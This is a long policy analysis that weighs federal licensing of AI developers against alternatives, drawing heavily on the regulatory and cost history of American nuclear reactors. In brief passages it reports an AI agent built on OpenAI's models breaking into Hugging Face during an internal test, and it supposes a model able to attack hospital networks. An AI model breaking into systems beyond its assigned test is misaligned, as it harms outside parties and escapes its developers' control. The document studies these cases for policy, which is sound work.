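Amazon is an example of what Jayapal has in mind. It rents computing power to other AI developers and also makes its own Nova models, so a start-up that rents from Amazon is paying a competitor. Amazon might give its own models the best chips or the lowest prices. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* that Jayapal confirmed Amazon's cloud division would have to choose one business and sell the other. An independent cloud company would have less reason to hold the start-up back.

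A charter gives the government unusual power over a large company because the government can withdraw it. An antitrust agency normally has to prove its case in court while the company keeps operating. But the rule against owning both infrastructure and AI systems could work without a charter. In 2021 Jayapal introduced a bill that used an ordinary prohibition to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that created conflicts of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved it.

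The charter could also hurt the small companies it is supposed to help. Every AI company would need one, whatever its size, and charter fees would pay for the new authority. Each company would need an independent chief safety officer, and a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate on its board. Microsoft could find these people easily, but a start-up with six employees might need more people for oversight than for engineering. A start-up that grew to $1 billion would also need approval from Congress, where its largest rivals have lobbyists. Exempting companies below a certain size would avoid some of these problems, but Jayapal is also concerned about everyday harm to users, which small companies can cause too. Her op-ed *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) begins with a 19-year-old who died after, she writes, ChatGPT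 gave him false medical information about drugs.

The effect on competition would depend on details Jayapal has not settled. Her framework does not define "AI company", and it was still not a bill in late November. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027.

### Three ways to supervise without a licence

Many critics of licensing also oppose leaving AI companies unregulated. *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024) is by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages more than three million licences to use the airwaves. He found that these licences enriched their holders. Broadcasters were supposed to provide competition, fairness and a diversity of voices in return, but they gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop those duties.

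He would keep two parts of Sam Altman's 2023 proposal, safety standards and a new agency to enforce them, and drop the licence. The standards would apply to every AI provider and cover a product's effects rather than its design. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC did not tell the manufacturer how to build Elmo, but it did not allow the toy to interfere with other people's radios.

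His experience with broadcasters is a fair warning about what can happen to a licence's conditions, but weaker evidence that an AI licence would create monopolies. A broadcasting licence has to exclude competitors because two radio stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, but a reactor or AI licence does not have to. Elmo is also an awkward example for an opponent of prior checks, because a certification seal on a toy implies that somebody checked its design before it went on sale.

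Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried about which companies the rules cover. They would regulate large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. In their sample wording, the rules apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect a spending threshold to spare start-ups and to need updating less often than a compute threshold.

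Some critics think compute thresholds are already failing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by spending more time on each question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet training it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold set in a Californian bill. It is also hard to say what counts as training. A developer might use one model to write practice material for another, or restart a run that failed halfway, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to count that computation.

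A company can also create dangers unrelated to the size of its models. An employee might sabotage its safety systems, or a foreign government might steal an algorithm that makes training cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so approving products one at a time makes more sense for drugs.

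Regulation of companies could still include a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan list possible requirements, from publishing safety information to the continuous inspections and site licences used in nuclear power, without choosing among them. An advocate of AI licensing could use their $1 billion threshold.

They would also object to much of the Brookings plan. Rules about how people use AI can affect far more businesses than rules for its developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Texas bill, which legislators considered until March 2025, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. A business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. A standard that applies to everyone may therefore cost small firms more than a licence that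 only ten large firms need.

By April 2026 Ball had left the White House, where he had helped draft the government's AI Action Plan, and he took a clearer position on licensing. He thought no single body could understand everything a general-purpose technology might do, from hacking to biology. He expected AI companies or their opponents to put political pressure on such a body, and he thought it would have too much power over a technology that the whole economy uses. But he thought Mythos had made it unlikely that leaving the companies alone would work.

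His alternative has three parts. Developers would disclose how they handle the most serious risks, under a national version of the laws in California and New York. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would test frontier systems for threats to national security. Private organisations, such as Apollo Research, would inspect the largest developers and check whether their safety claims were true.

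The concern about power applies more strongly to a licence than to an order to stop. An official who dislikes a company can hurt it by leaving its licence application unanswered, without accusing it of anything. To stop a model that is already on sale, the official has to issue an order, which the company can challenge in court. But an agency that can shut down any frontier system is still very powerful, so Ball's objection would also count against some alternatives to a licence.

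### Could officials stop a dangerous model in time?

Suppose a company plans to release a model that can break into hospital networks. Under the Brookings plan, the new agency could require the company to have experts attack the model and look for dangers before release, and could punish it for skipping this step. But most of the agency's work would concern harmful effects after release.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe rules that would require a developer to report regularly on new abilities and disclose any major decision likely to cause a severe risk. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a 2026 draft bill in Congress that would make large frontier developers publish a safety plan. Disclosure might let officials learn about the hospital model before its release, and under Ball's plan federal testers might find the danger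 themselves. None of these measures would let anyone forbid the release. Anthropic held Mythos back voluntarily, and another company might decide differently.

The government would need the power to stop releases, and Congress could grant it without requiring a licence. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order certain large developers to slow or shut down a system after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers would have 15 days to report the incident, and a company that defied an emergency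 order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the maximum penalty would be a little over a third of daily revenue.

Fifteen days might be soon enough for a model that runs only on the developer's computers. The first hospital attacked would suffer, but the developer could switch the model off before criminals reached most of the others. Fifteen days would be too late for a model whose weights had leaked, since LLaMA's weights spread in about half that time. A shutdown order would then stop only the developer's copy.

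The bill might also exclude an incident that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it. An AI agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing, but this break-in began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

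A licence to release models would not have prevented that break-in either, because OpenAI had not yet asked to release anything. A company licence or a training-run permit might have helped if it had required safer testing. Release approval also works only if the tests find the danger. If users discover six months after release that a new way of asking questions makes the model much better at hacking, officials will still need a way to stop its use. Anderljung and colleagues accept this and suggest that developers repeat a short risk assessment every three months or so and stay able to withdraw a model quickly.

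The two approaches are most alike when developers must give notice before a release and officials can object. With 30 days' notice, testers could examine the hospital model while it was still on the company's computers. If they found nothing wrong, or had no time to look, the company could release it, whereas under a licence it would have to keep waiting for approval. This arrangement would limit the delays a slow agency could cause, but it would let through any dangerous model the agency was too busy to test.

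### Where the three views part

People who fear a regulatory moat, people who want a licence and people who want oversight without one disagree on five points that evidence from nuclear power and AI could help to settle:

- **How much licensing cost nuclear power.** Opponents of an AI licence blame the NRC for much of the time and money that American reactors take. Supporters can reply that construction problems and expensive loans may matter more, and that an AI developer would not inherit those.
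- **Whether licensing kept new reactor companies out.** If start-ups failed because they could not afford the NRC's reviews, the moat argument gains its best nuclear evidence. If they ran out of customers or could not make their designs work, it loses much of its force.
- **Whether a regulator can decide faster without becoming less safe.** Supporters of licensing need this to be possible, because an AI model can become outdated within months. Many of their critics expect an agency either to be slow or to stop checking properly.
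- **Whether thresholds spare small firms.** Ball and Ramakrishnan think a high spending line would. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework has no such line for high-risk uses, and Jayapal would require a charter even below $1 billion.
- **What happens to open-weight models.** Anderljung and colleagues value them but would keep the most dangerous abilities out of open release until developers can show that it is safe. The Brookings author expects people to modify and run free models whatever the licensing rules say, much as pirate radio stations broadcast without a licence. The FCC once traced one of those stations to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, but a model running on a laptop sends out no signal to follow.

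## How much of a reactor's cost comes from regulation

The first premise of the nuclear argument against AI licensing is that the NRC made reactors slower and more expensive to build. American reactors did become both. *A Strategy for Financing the Nuclear Future*, by NCEA, a think tank that wants the country to build more large reactors, compares the 94 reactors now running in the United States. The 43 finished before 1979 took a median of 6 years to build and cost an average of $1,897 per kilowatt of capacity. The 51 finished since then took a median of 12.2 years and cost an average of $7,627 per kilowatt. Both costs are in 2024 dollars and include interest. Regulation explains some of that fourfold increase, but researchers disagree about how much, and licensing is only one part of regulation.

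### Three ways that rules add cost

A rule can raise a reactor's cost by requiring the company to build more. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant burned a room that held the cables for several backup safety systems. *Nuclear Power in the Context of Climate Change* (Kemp and Van Doren, 2022), a working paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how the NRC then required plants to keep those cables in separate rooms. Separate rooms need more walls and cable, however quickly the NRC approves the design.

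A rule can also change during construction. If the company learns about the second cable room before construction starts, an engineer redraws the plan. If it learns after the concrete has set, workers have to break some of the concrete out while the electricians wait, usually on full pay. The finished plants might be identical, but the one changed during construction would cost much more.

The third way regulation raises the cost is through delay. A company building a reactor borrows money, or uses its own money, which could have earned a return elsewhere, and it sells no electricity until the plant is running. The cost of a year's delay is roughly the amount already spent multiplied by the interest rate. At 7 per cent interest, a year's delay costs about $350 million if the company has spent $5 billion, but only $14 million if it has spent $200 million.

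The timing of a delay therefore matters a great deal. With compound interest, a three-year wait for a licence before construction would cost the second company about $45 million. A one-year stoppage would cost the first company nearly eight times as much, plus the continuing cost of supervisors, guards and rented cranes.

Only some of these costs come from the licence itself. A government could require two cable rooms and inspect the plant afterwards, without making the company wait for permission. The company would still have to pay for the second room. A licence adds the wait, and it can make changes more expensive if each one needs fresh approval.

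The same distinction applies to the AI licences described earlier. A permit for a training run would delay a developer before it had spent most of the money, while release approval would delay a finished model. If the model had cost $1 billion to train, a year's delay would cost $70 million in interest alone, at a rate of 7 per cent.

### Costs before and after Three Mile Island

Most studies of reactor costs use the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built instantly, with no interest during construction. This makes it easier to compare plants built when interest rates were different, but it leaves out much of the cost of delay.

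Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all reactors ever built, for *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). They found that costs rose rapidly in the United States, rose much more mildly in many other countries, and sometimes fell. They concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently tend to become more expensive.

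Their American results, which Kemp and Van Doren summarise, divide the reactors into four groups. Costs fell among the early demonstration reactors and among the "turnkey" reactors of the mid-1960s, which manufacturers sold as finished plants. Costs then rose by 190 per cent across the 48 reactors that companies started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Among the 51 reactors finished after the accident, costs rose by a further 50 to 200 per cent.

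In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Nordhaus blames regulation for two jumps in the cost and construction time of reactors. The larger one followed the Three Mile Island accident, when the NRC stopped issuing licences for a time and introduced hundreds of new requirements, from fire protection to backup cooling. Reactors under construction during the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build. The smaller jump followed a 1971 court decision, Calvert Cliffs, that applied a broad reading of the new National Environmental Policy Act to reactor licensing. Licensing stopped for two years. Reactors finished under the rules that followed took over two years longer to build than earlier ones and cost about 25 per cent more.

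The timing supports Nordhaus, and one would expect new rules to add the most cost to reactors that were half-built in 1979. But costs had almost tripled among the 48 reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident, and the Calvert Cliffs jump is much too small to explain that increase. The later reactors were also about 30 per cent larger on average and were built when inflation was high.

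Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus also found that after 1979 the reactors with the longest construction times had the highest overnight costs. They took this as a sign that licensing, regulatory delays or mandatory changes were responsible. But any construction delay, even one caused by a late delivery of pipes, raises the overnight cost because the owner has to pay the site's managers for longer.

### The dispute over the data

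In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected most strongly to the original study's use of overnight costs, which exclude the interest that investors pay over the years it takes to build a reactor. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues made the same objection in their reply, *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, citing the study's figure that interest made up an average of 46 per cent of the upfront cost of an American reactor. At that share, a reactor with an overnight cost of $5 billion would cost about $9.3 billion with interest.

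The critics raised this omission to show that nuclear power was more expensive than Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus had suggested. If regulators caused some of the delays, it also means that overnight costs understate the harm regulators did.

Koomey and colleagues agreed that Three Mile Island had raised costs, partly through new regulations and partly through longer and therefore more expensive borrowing. They warned against giving the accident too much weight, because 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations came before it. They also thought the early demonstration plants, most of them a small fraction of the size of a modern reactor, were a poor guide to later costs.

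Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, responded that their critics had mixed up several measurements, including the change in actual costs from plant to plant and the gap between a plant's estimate and its final bill. Suppose one reactor costs $4 billion, and the next is estimated at $2 billion but costs $3 billion. The second is 50 per cent over budget but 25 per cent cheaper than the first. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection about interest.

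None of the three teams measured how much of any cost increase came from regulation. They disagreed about how fast costs had risen, and they explained the rise by pointing to events from the same period.

### Where the extra money went

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues tried to identify the causes of rising construction costs from itemized costs. They found that the overnight costs of 107 American plants more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. They then took one type of plant, with a Westinghouse reactor whose design stayed the same, and divided its cost into 61 accounts for 1976 and for 1987.

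Indirect costs caused 72 per cent of the increase. These are the costs of supporting construction, such as head-office engineers, site supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. The direct costs of steel, concrete, machines and installation labour caused the other 28 per cent.

Some indirect costs also come from regulation. When a new rule forces an engineer to redo a set of drawings, for example, the engineer's salary is an indirect cost. In 1988, the government database that supplied the figures listed the causes of these costs as the multiplication of safety rules and the companies' reaction to them, along with rework, constantly changing designs, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale.

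To separate the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues looked closely at the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around a reactor. They calculated the direct cost of each part from the amount of material, its price, the workers' wages and how fast the workers installed it. In simplified form:

cost per cubic metre = price of materials + (hourly wage ÷ cubic metres installed per hour)

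If a worker earns $40 per hour and installs half a cubic metre of concrete per hour, labour costs $80 per cubic metre. If output halves, labour costs $160 per cubic metre, even though the wage and the design have not changed.

Between 1976 and 1987, the dimensions of the building stayed the same, but the amount of steel installed per hour of work fell by 40 per cent and the amount of concrete by 50 per cent. Productivity in nuclear construction fell five to six times faster than in construction as a whole, with an especially sharp drop between 1979 and 1980. Interviews with workers found that they were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, work areas were overcrowded, or another crew was in the way.

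Between 1987 and 2017, by contrast, most of the increase came from a new design, Westinghouse's AP1000. This reactor can cool itself in an emergency without pumps or operators, because air flows naturally between a steel vessel and a separate concrete building. The steel therefore has to stand without support from the concrete, and is five times as thick as before.

Eash-Gates and colleagues grouped the causes of the whole cost increase from 1976 to 2017, using their knowledge of construction and a review of patents and journal articles. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to research and development, including the new design, and about 70 per cent to changes in how people worked on the site. The second group includes interference with construction by NRC inspectors and other safety staff, which accounted for about 30 per cent of the total increase. The rest of that group was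 a decline in workers' performance that no regulation had directly required.

The 30 per cent figure is a share of the increase in the direct cost of one building, so people who cite it as regulation's share of the cost of a reactor are misreading it. The building made up only 3 to 4 per cent of the plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. If the building's direct cost had risen from $100 million to $220 million, safety interference would account for about $36 million of the $120 million increase.

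The figure may also be too low, even for the containment building. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 for safety as well as simplicity, but Eash-Gates and colleagues count all of the design's cost as research and development. They do the same with some of the productivity lost after the NRC demanded more detailed records of how workers placed concrete and tested steel. They say they could not strictly separate safety from the other purposes of such changes.

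### Estimates for the whole plant

Econometric studies from the period suggest that regulation had a larger effect. These studies compare the costs of many plants and use statistics to separate the effect of tighter rules from that of other factors, such as plant size. Kemp and Van Doren cite a 1988 article by Robin Cantor and James Hewlett for the estimate that growing and unstable safety regulation raised construction costs by 10 to 25 per cent a year. They also cite Soon Paik and William Schriver, who estimated in 1980 that regulation had raised costs by nearly 70 per cent between 1967 and 1974.

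These estimates are further apart than they look. Over seven years, an increase of 10 per cent a year compounds to 95 per cent, and an increase of 25 per cent a year to 377 per cent. Paik and Schriver's result is equivalent to about 8 per cent a year, below the bottom of the other range. One reason to be cautious about all such estimates is that rules became stricter while wages rose and plants became more complicated. Unless a study measures each of these well, its estimate for one can include the effect of another.

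*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compared two model plants with the same reactor type and capacity, which engineers had based on the industry's experience up to 1987. The well-run plant had an overnight cost of $1.456 billion and took 72 months to build. The plant with median experience had an overnight cost of $2.529 billion and took 98 months.

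With interest at 4 per cent, the gap between the two came to $1.31 billion. Forsyth and colleagues used a set of equations to divide it among those who had caused it:

| Who caused the extra cost | Share of the extra cost | Share of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management team | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

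The regulator's share is about $290 million, but it depends heavily on one assumption. Rework caused by an unfinished design could be the fault of the NRC, which often demanded changes at the time, or of a company that started building too soon. Forsyth and colleagues assigned all of it to the regulator, which accounts for about 17 of the 22 percentage points. The results also depend on the assumed skill of the builders. When Forsyth and colleagues lowered it from medium-high to medium, the subcontractors' share rose from 26.1 to 38.2 per cent, which left less for the others. They describe the exercise as stylised, and it is not a measurement of real plants.

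Still, the two model plants are informative even without the equations. Both represent plants that entered service in 1987 under the NRC, and one cost 74 per cent more than the other. Good management evidently made a large difference even under the same regulator. The comparison cannot show how much regulation had added to the cost of both plants, because an expensive rule that every company followed would raise both costs without changing the gap.

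### Other causes in the 1970s and 1980s

Rising interest rates made every delay more expensive, whatever its cause. For a company with $5 billion tied up in a plant, a rise from 7 to 14 per cent would increase the cost of a year's delay from $350 million to $700 million. Overnight costs exclude interest, so high rates can help explain why owners paid so much and cancelled so many projects, but they explain little of the rise in overnight costs.

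Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected. A utility that no longer needs a plant by the planned date may slow construction to save cash. The reactor then takes longer and costs more, and a researcher who sees only the dates might blame the NRC for the delay. Weak demand is also a plausible explanation for many of the cancellations before Three Mile Island.

Poor management is probably the best documented of the rival causes. Forsyth and colleagues cite a US Energy Information Administration study of 67 reactors, which found that overnight costs were 35 per cent lower where the owner managed construction itself instead of hiring another company to do it. Some of that difference may reflect the utilities themselves, since those with strong engineering departments are more likely to take on the job. Other large projects also run over budget. In Gilbert and colleagues'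 data, nuclear reactors cost an average of 117 per cent more than planned, and hydroelectric dams 71 per cent more. Dams need permits too, but they don't have to satisfy a nuclear safety regulator. Wind farms, which use many identical factory-made machines, exceeded their budgets by only 8 per cent.

People also blame the lack of a standard design, but they disagree about how varied the American reactors were. NCEA counts more than 50 commercial designs in the current fleet, while the Breakthrough Institute describes two basic designs that Westinghouse and General Electric kept improving. Plants with the same reactor can still have different cooling systems, buildings and builders. This may be why Eash-Gates and colleagues found that building a design repeatedly did not make American reactors cheaper. Costs rose over time for all four of the most-built designs, and for three of them the first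 plant was the cheapest.

These causes also affect each other. If the rules change every year, a company that starts identical plants in 1970 and 1973 will finish with two different plants. A poorly organised company will have fewer drawings ready when construction begins, so each new rule will disrupt more of its work. Anyone who assigns separate percentages to regulation and management has to decide how to divide the costs that neither would have caused alone.

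### France, South Korea and Britain

France and South Korea also license reactors, but their costs rose less than American costs, or even fell. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* argues that all the evidence of costs rising dramatically as countries built more reactors came from the United States. If that is correct, requiring a licence is not enough by itself to make reactors unaffordable.

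Costs did rise in France, however, and may have risen more than the data show. France imported a Westinghouse design, adapted it, and built three series of its own, each more expensive than the one before. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus took their French figures from the national audit office. According to Koomey and colleagues, the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, so the overnight cost of the French reactors was €83 billion rather than €73 billion. With all interest included, the total was €106 billion.

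In South Korea, overnight costs fell by half between the first reactor, in 1971, and the most recent ones in the study. It is the only country where costs appear to have fallen in the modern era, but the figures came privately from the national nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that the study gives the number of South Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 or 28 in different places, when the country had 24 in 2014. They suspect that some of the reported costs were estimates for unfinished reactors.

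Even if the South Korean numbers are right, they do not show what the country did differently. After trying nine imported reactors of three designs, it built the same domestic design repeatedly. The state owned the nuclear industry, so fewer separate companies could sue each other over late deliveries. South Korea may also have had more stable safety rules, but the study did not test this. Opponents of the NRC can cite South Korea as evidence that better regulation is cheaper, and defenders can argue from the same case that regulation was never the main problem.

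More recently, the British government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, reported in November 2025 that a fragmented and overcautious system was adding unnecessary expense. One of its examples was Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in Somerset, where measures to protect fish cost about £700 million. This is good evidence that complying with a rule can be very expensive. But the fish measures come from environmental rules, and they are a small part of a project that costs tens of billions of pounds.

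The cost of a rule also has to be compared with what it achieves. Kemp and Van Doren cite research that found more expensive French reactors performed better on indicators of reliability and accident risk. The research did not establish whether the improvement was worth the money.

### What went wrong at Vogtle

The two newest large reactors in the United States are Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. NCEA puts their total cost at $34.9 billion, compared with an original budget of $14.3 billion, and their construction time at 10 to 11 years instead of five. Financing accounted for about $7 billion of the total. The Vogtle units and two reactors of the same AP1000 design at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina were the first American projects to start under a combined licence. The owners of the Summer reactors abandoned them in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

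The NRC contributed to the problems before construction had properly started. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse had applied for approval of the AP1000, a new rule required reactor buildings to withstand the impact of a large airliner. Westinghouse had to redesign the containment building, and NCEA attributes a delay of more than three years to this change. The Fukushima disaster in 2011 led to further revisions and a delay of several months. In 2012 the NRC found that the steel bars in the foundation of Unit 3 did not match the approved design, and the owners needed another six months to get a fix approved.

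Most of the later problems began with the companies. They started construction without complete detailed engineering plans. The AP1000 was so compact that workers found some parts difficult or impossible to install. Factories delivered large prefabricated sections that did not meet specifications, and crews had to rework them on site. The manufacturer recalled the reactor coolant pumps, which took two years to fix. Westinghouse had designed reactors for decades but had never been in charge of building one, and in 2017 it went bankrupt. The pandemic disrupted the site a few years later.

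Crews at Vogtle and V.C. Summer installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly, and steel 3 to 4 times more slowly, than the industry's estimating guidelines assumed, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues.

Licensing and incomplete design also made each other's delays worse. The combined licence covered a specific design, so the companies needed the NRC's approval for many of the changes they made during construction, and the two reactors went through 391 licence amendments. The companies would have needed far fewer changes if the drawings had been complete, and each change would have caused less delay if the NRC had handled changes more flexibly. NCEA blames both sides, and thinks the NRC should have expected changes because American builders had been making them since the 1960s.

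No published account divides the $20.6 billion overrun between these causes. The closest figure for regulatory delay comes from Forsyth and colleagues, who mention a dispute of about $800 million between Vogtle's owners and contractors over late approvals. That would be about 4 per cent of the overrun. However, the companies were still arguing about this sum in 2012, and it cannot include the later amendments.

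The interest example suggests why the early delays may have cost less than their length implies. The aircraft rule held up the project for three years, but the owners had not yet poured the concrete for the reactors, so they had much less money tied up than when the pumps had to go back. The rule also added a permanent cost, because it required a stronger building.

Vogtle's two older reactors, completed in the late 1980s under the two-step licensing system, cost between $11,000 and $15,000 per kilowatt in 2024 dollars, compared with about $16,000 for the new ones. The combined licence evidently did not make reactors cheaper. Unit 4 reportedly cost about 20 per cent less than Unit 3 under the same licensing rules, which suggests that the crews had learned from their mistakes.

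### Why there is no figure for licensing alone

To isolate the effect of licensing on cost, researchers would need to compare similar reactors that had to meet the same safety standards. Some would need permission before construction and operation, while others would face only inspections and penalties. No such comparison exists, because every commercial reactor in the United States has needed a licence. Comparing reactors before and after 1971 or 1979 doesn't help much, since the safety standards and the licensing process changed together.

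It is also hard to know what companies would have built without the rules. The owner of a plant worth billions of dollars has good reason to protect it from fire, so some utilities would probably have separated their safety cables after Browns Ferry anyway. For them, the rule added little or nothing to the cost. A rule about airliner crashes is different, because few companies would have paid for protection against them voluntarily.

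The existing estimates cannot be combined into a range because they measure different things. The 22 per cent from Forsyth and colleagues is a share of the gap between two model plants, the 30 per cent from Eash-Gates and colleagues is a share of the rise in the cost of one building, and the econometric studies measure growth over several years. All of them concern safety regulation in general, so there is no defensible range for the share of a reactor's cost that comes from licensing alone. Any single percentage rests on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data.

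There is much better evidence that regulation as a whole added substantially to American reactor costs, especially when the rules changed after construction had begun. Even Koomey and colleagues, who dispute much else, accept that new requirements after Three Mile Island made reactors more expensive. For AI, this is a stronger argument against unstable standards than against licences themselves. A developer that had spent $1 billion training a model to meet a safety test might have to retrain it if the agency changed the test, much as a utility might have to break up new concrete if reactor rules changed. This could happen whether the test was a condition of a licence or an ordinary legal requirement.

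## What an NRC review costs a new reactor company, and whether it kept companies out

The NRC bills applicants for its reviews, so the price of a review is on record, though nobody can isolate the effect of licensing on the cost of American reactors. Opponents of AI licensing believe that these bills and the years of waiting kept new reactor companies out and so protected the old ones. There is good evidence that reviews were expensive and slow, but much weaker evidence that incumbents benefited.

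### What the NRC charges

Under fee recovery, an applicant also pays for the hours NRC staff spend learning how an unfamiliar reactor works. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives the hours for completed reviews. The last column below is the average hours multiplied by the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, plus the average bill for outside contractors where the NRC gives one.

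| Type of review | Staff hours, lowest to highest | Average hours | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design certification (6) | 108,000 to 257,104 | 179,395 | $56.9 million |
| Combined licence (8 sites) | 44,269 to 178,160 | 89,261 | $33.3 million |
| Early site permit (6) | 14,626 to 64,940 | 29,104 | $12.0 million |
| Licence amendment | 30 to 1,819 | 263 | $83,000 |

These figures exclude talks before the application, which can last years. NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2023) prices the same number of hours at $290 each, so the same review became 9 per cent more expensive in two years. Developers of advanced reactors have paid a reduced rate since October 2025.

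A single amendment costs little, but if each of the 391 amendments at Vogtle took the average time, together they cost about $33 million, as much as an average combined licence.

These sums matter more to a start-up than to the builder of a large plant. A review of 100,000 staff hours costs $31.7 million at the 2024 rate, which is about 0.3 per cent of the price of a $10 billion plant but nearly a third of the money of a start-up that has raised $100 million. If the review lasts three years and the start-up spends $2 million a month on everything else, the fees would cut the time its money lasts from 50 months to just under 35. The company would then run out of money shortly before the review ended.

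Licensing adds more per kilowatt to a small reactor because the cost is spread over fewer kilowatts. An average combined licence adds about $15 per kilowatt to a pair of reactors the size of Vogtle's new ones. If a 20-megawatt reactor needed the same number of review hours, its licence would add about $1,665 per kilowatt. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, an entire gas plant cost $898 per kilowatt to build in 2023. A small reactor is simpler and should need fewer hours. A company that sold 50 identical reactors could also spread the cost of the design review over all of them, but it would have to pay for the review before selling the first.

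### What the company spends on its own application

The NRC's fees are usually a small part of what a company spends before it gets a licence. In a 2015 post on the NRC's blog, *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews*, Bradford corrected the belief that the agency charged $800 million to certify a design. Most of that sum was the designer's own spending on developing and testing its reactor. Companies with large water-cooled reactors had recently paid $50 million to $75 million in fees. One developer of a small reactor had invested about $300 million, of which $4 million had gone to the NRC, but it had not yet filed its application, so most of its fees were still to come.

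Rod Adams, who founded a now-defunct reactor company, replied underneath that the small reactor was a refined version of familiar technology. He wrote that a company with a really different design might pay $5,600 an hour to hold classes for 20 regulators. His point fits the argument about medical devices that the first company pays to educate the regulator and later ones benefit.

It is harder to say how much of a company's own spending is due to licensing. *Full Speed Ahead* (Madison 2026) reports that TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, spent more than a million staff hours preparing its application for a reactor in Wyoming. That is about 11 times the hours in an average combined licence review. If an hour of an engineer's time costs $150, the application cost more than $150 million. TerraPower would have needed to do much of this work even without licensing, such as calculating how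 to remove the reactor's heat. The rest went into proving to outsiders what the engineers already believed, and no company has published how much of its work falls into each category.

### Review times and the mandatory hearing

In 2007 an NRC task force expected a combined licence to take about 42 months, including 30 for the staff's reviews and 12 for hearings and the final decision. The owner of Turkey Point, a Florida plant, applied to add two AP1000 reactors in June 2009 and got its licence in April 2018, more than twice as long as the task force expected. By then the Commission had licensed the AP1000 at four other sites, but Turkey Point still took about 89,000 staff hours, almost exactly the average, according to a Columbia University study, *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Burns, 2023).

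The NRC did not cause all of these long waits. Opponents of the Turkey Point project fought it before the licensing board from 2010 to 2017. In Virginia, the utility Dominion changed its choice of reactor for the North Anna site and later changed it back, and each change required new documents. At Vogtle, where the owners firmly intended to build, the licence took just under four years.

The mandatory hearing added time that neither side could avoid. Congress introduced it in 1957 because of the experimental reactor on Lake Erie that was later the subject of a Supreme Court case. The Atomic Energy Commission had withheld its safety advisers' doubts from the state of Michigan, and Congress wanted licensing decisions made in the open. Congressional staff expected an uncontested hearing to take about a day.

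The Turkey Point hearing took only a day, with about three hours of presentations and 90 minutes of questions, but the NRC's technical staff spent 5,591 hours on it, mostly preparing written answers and testimony. That cost $1.47 million at the hourly rate at the time. The NRC estimated that future hearings on combined licences would take 6,000 to 6,750 staff hours, which Bowen and colleagues convert to $1.8 million to $2.0 million. Assuming that the applicant spends the same amount, they put the total at up to $4.05 million.

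Delay probably costs a start-up more than the NRC's bill does. Burdick, Wagner and Gehin (2023), in *Recommendations to Improve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Licensing and Approval Process*, examined 13 licences and permits and found that the hearing added four to seven months, most often six, after the staff had finished its review. A company that spends $2 million a month would use up $12 million in six months of waiting for a decision that was almost certain. The hearing did not change the staff's findings in any of the 13 cases, although the Commission added conditions at Vogtle and V.C. Summer, mainly because of Fukushima.

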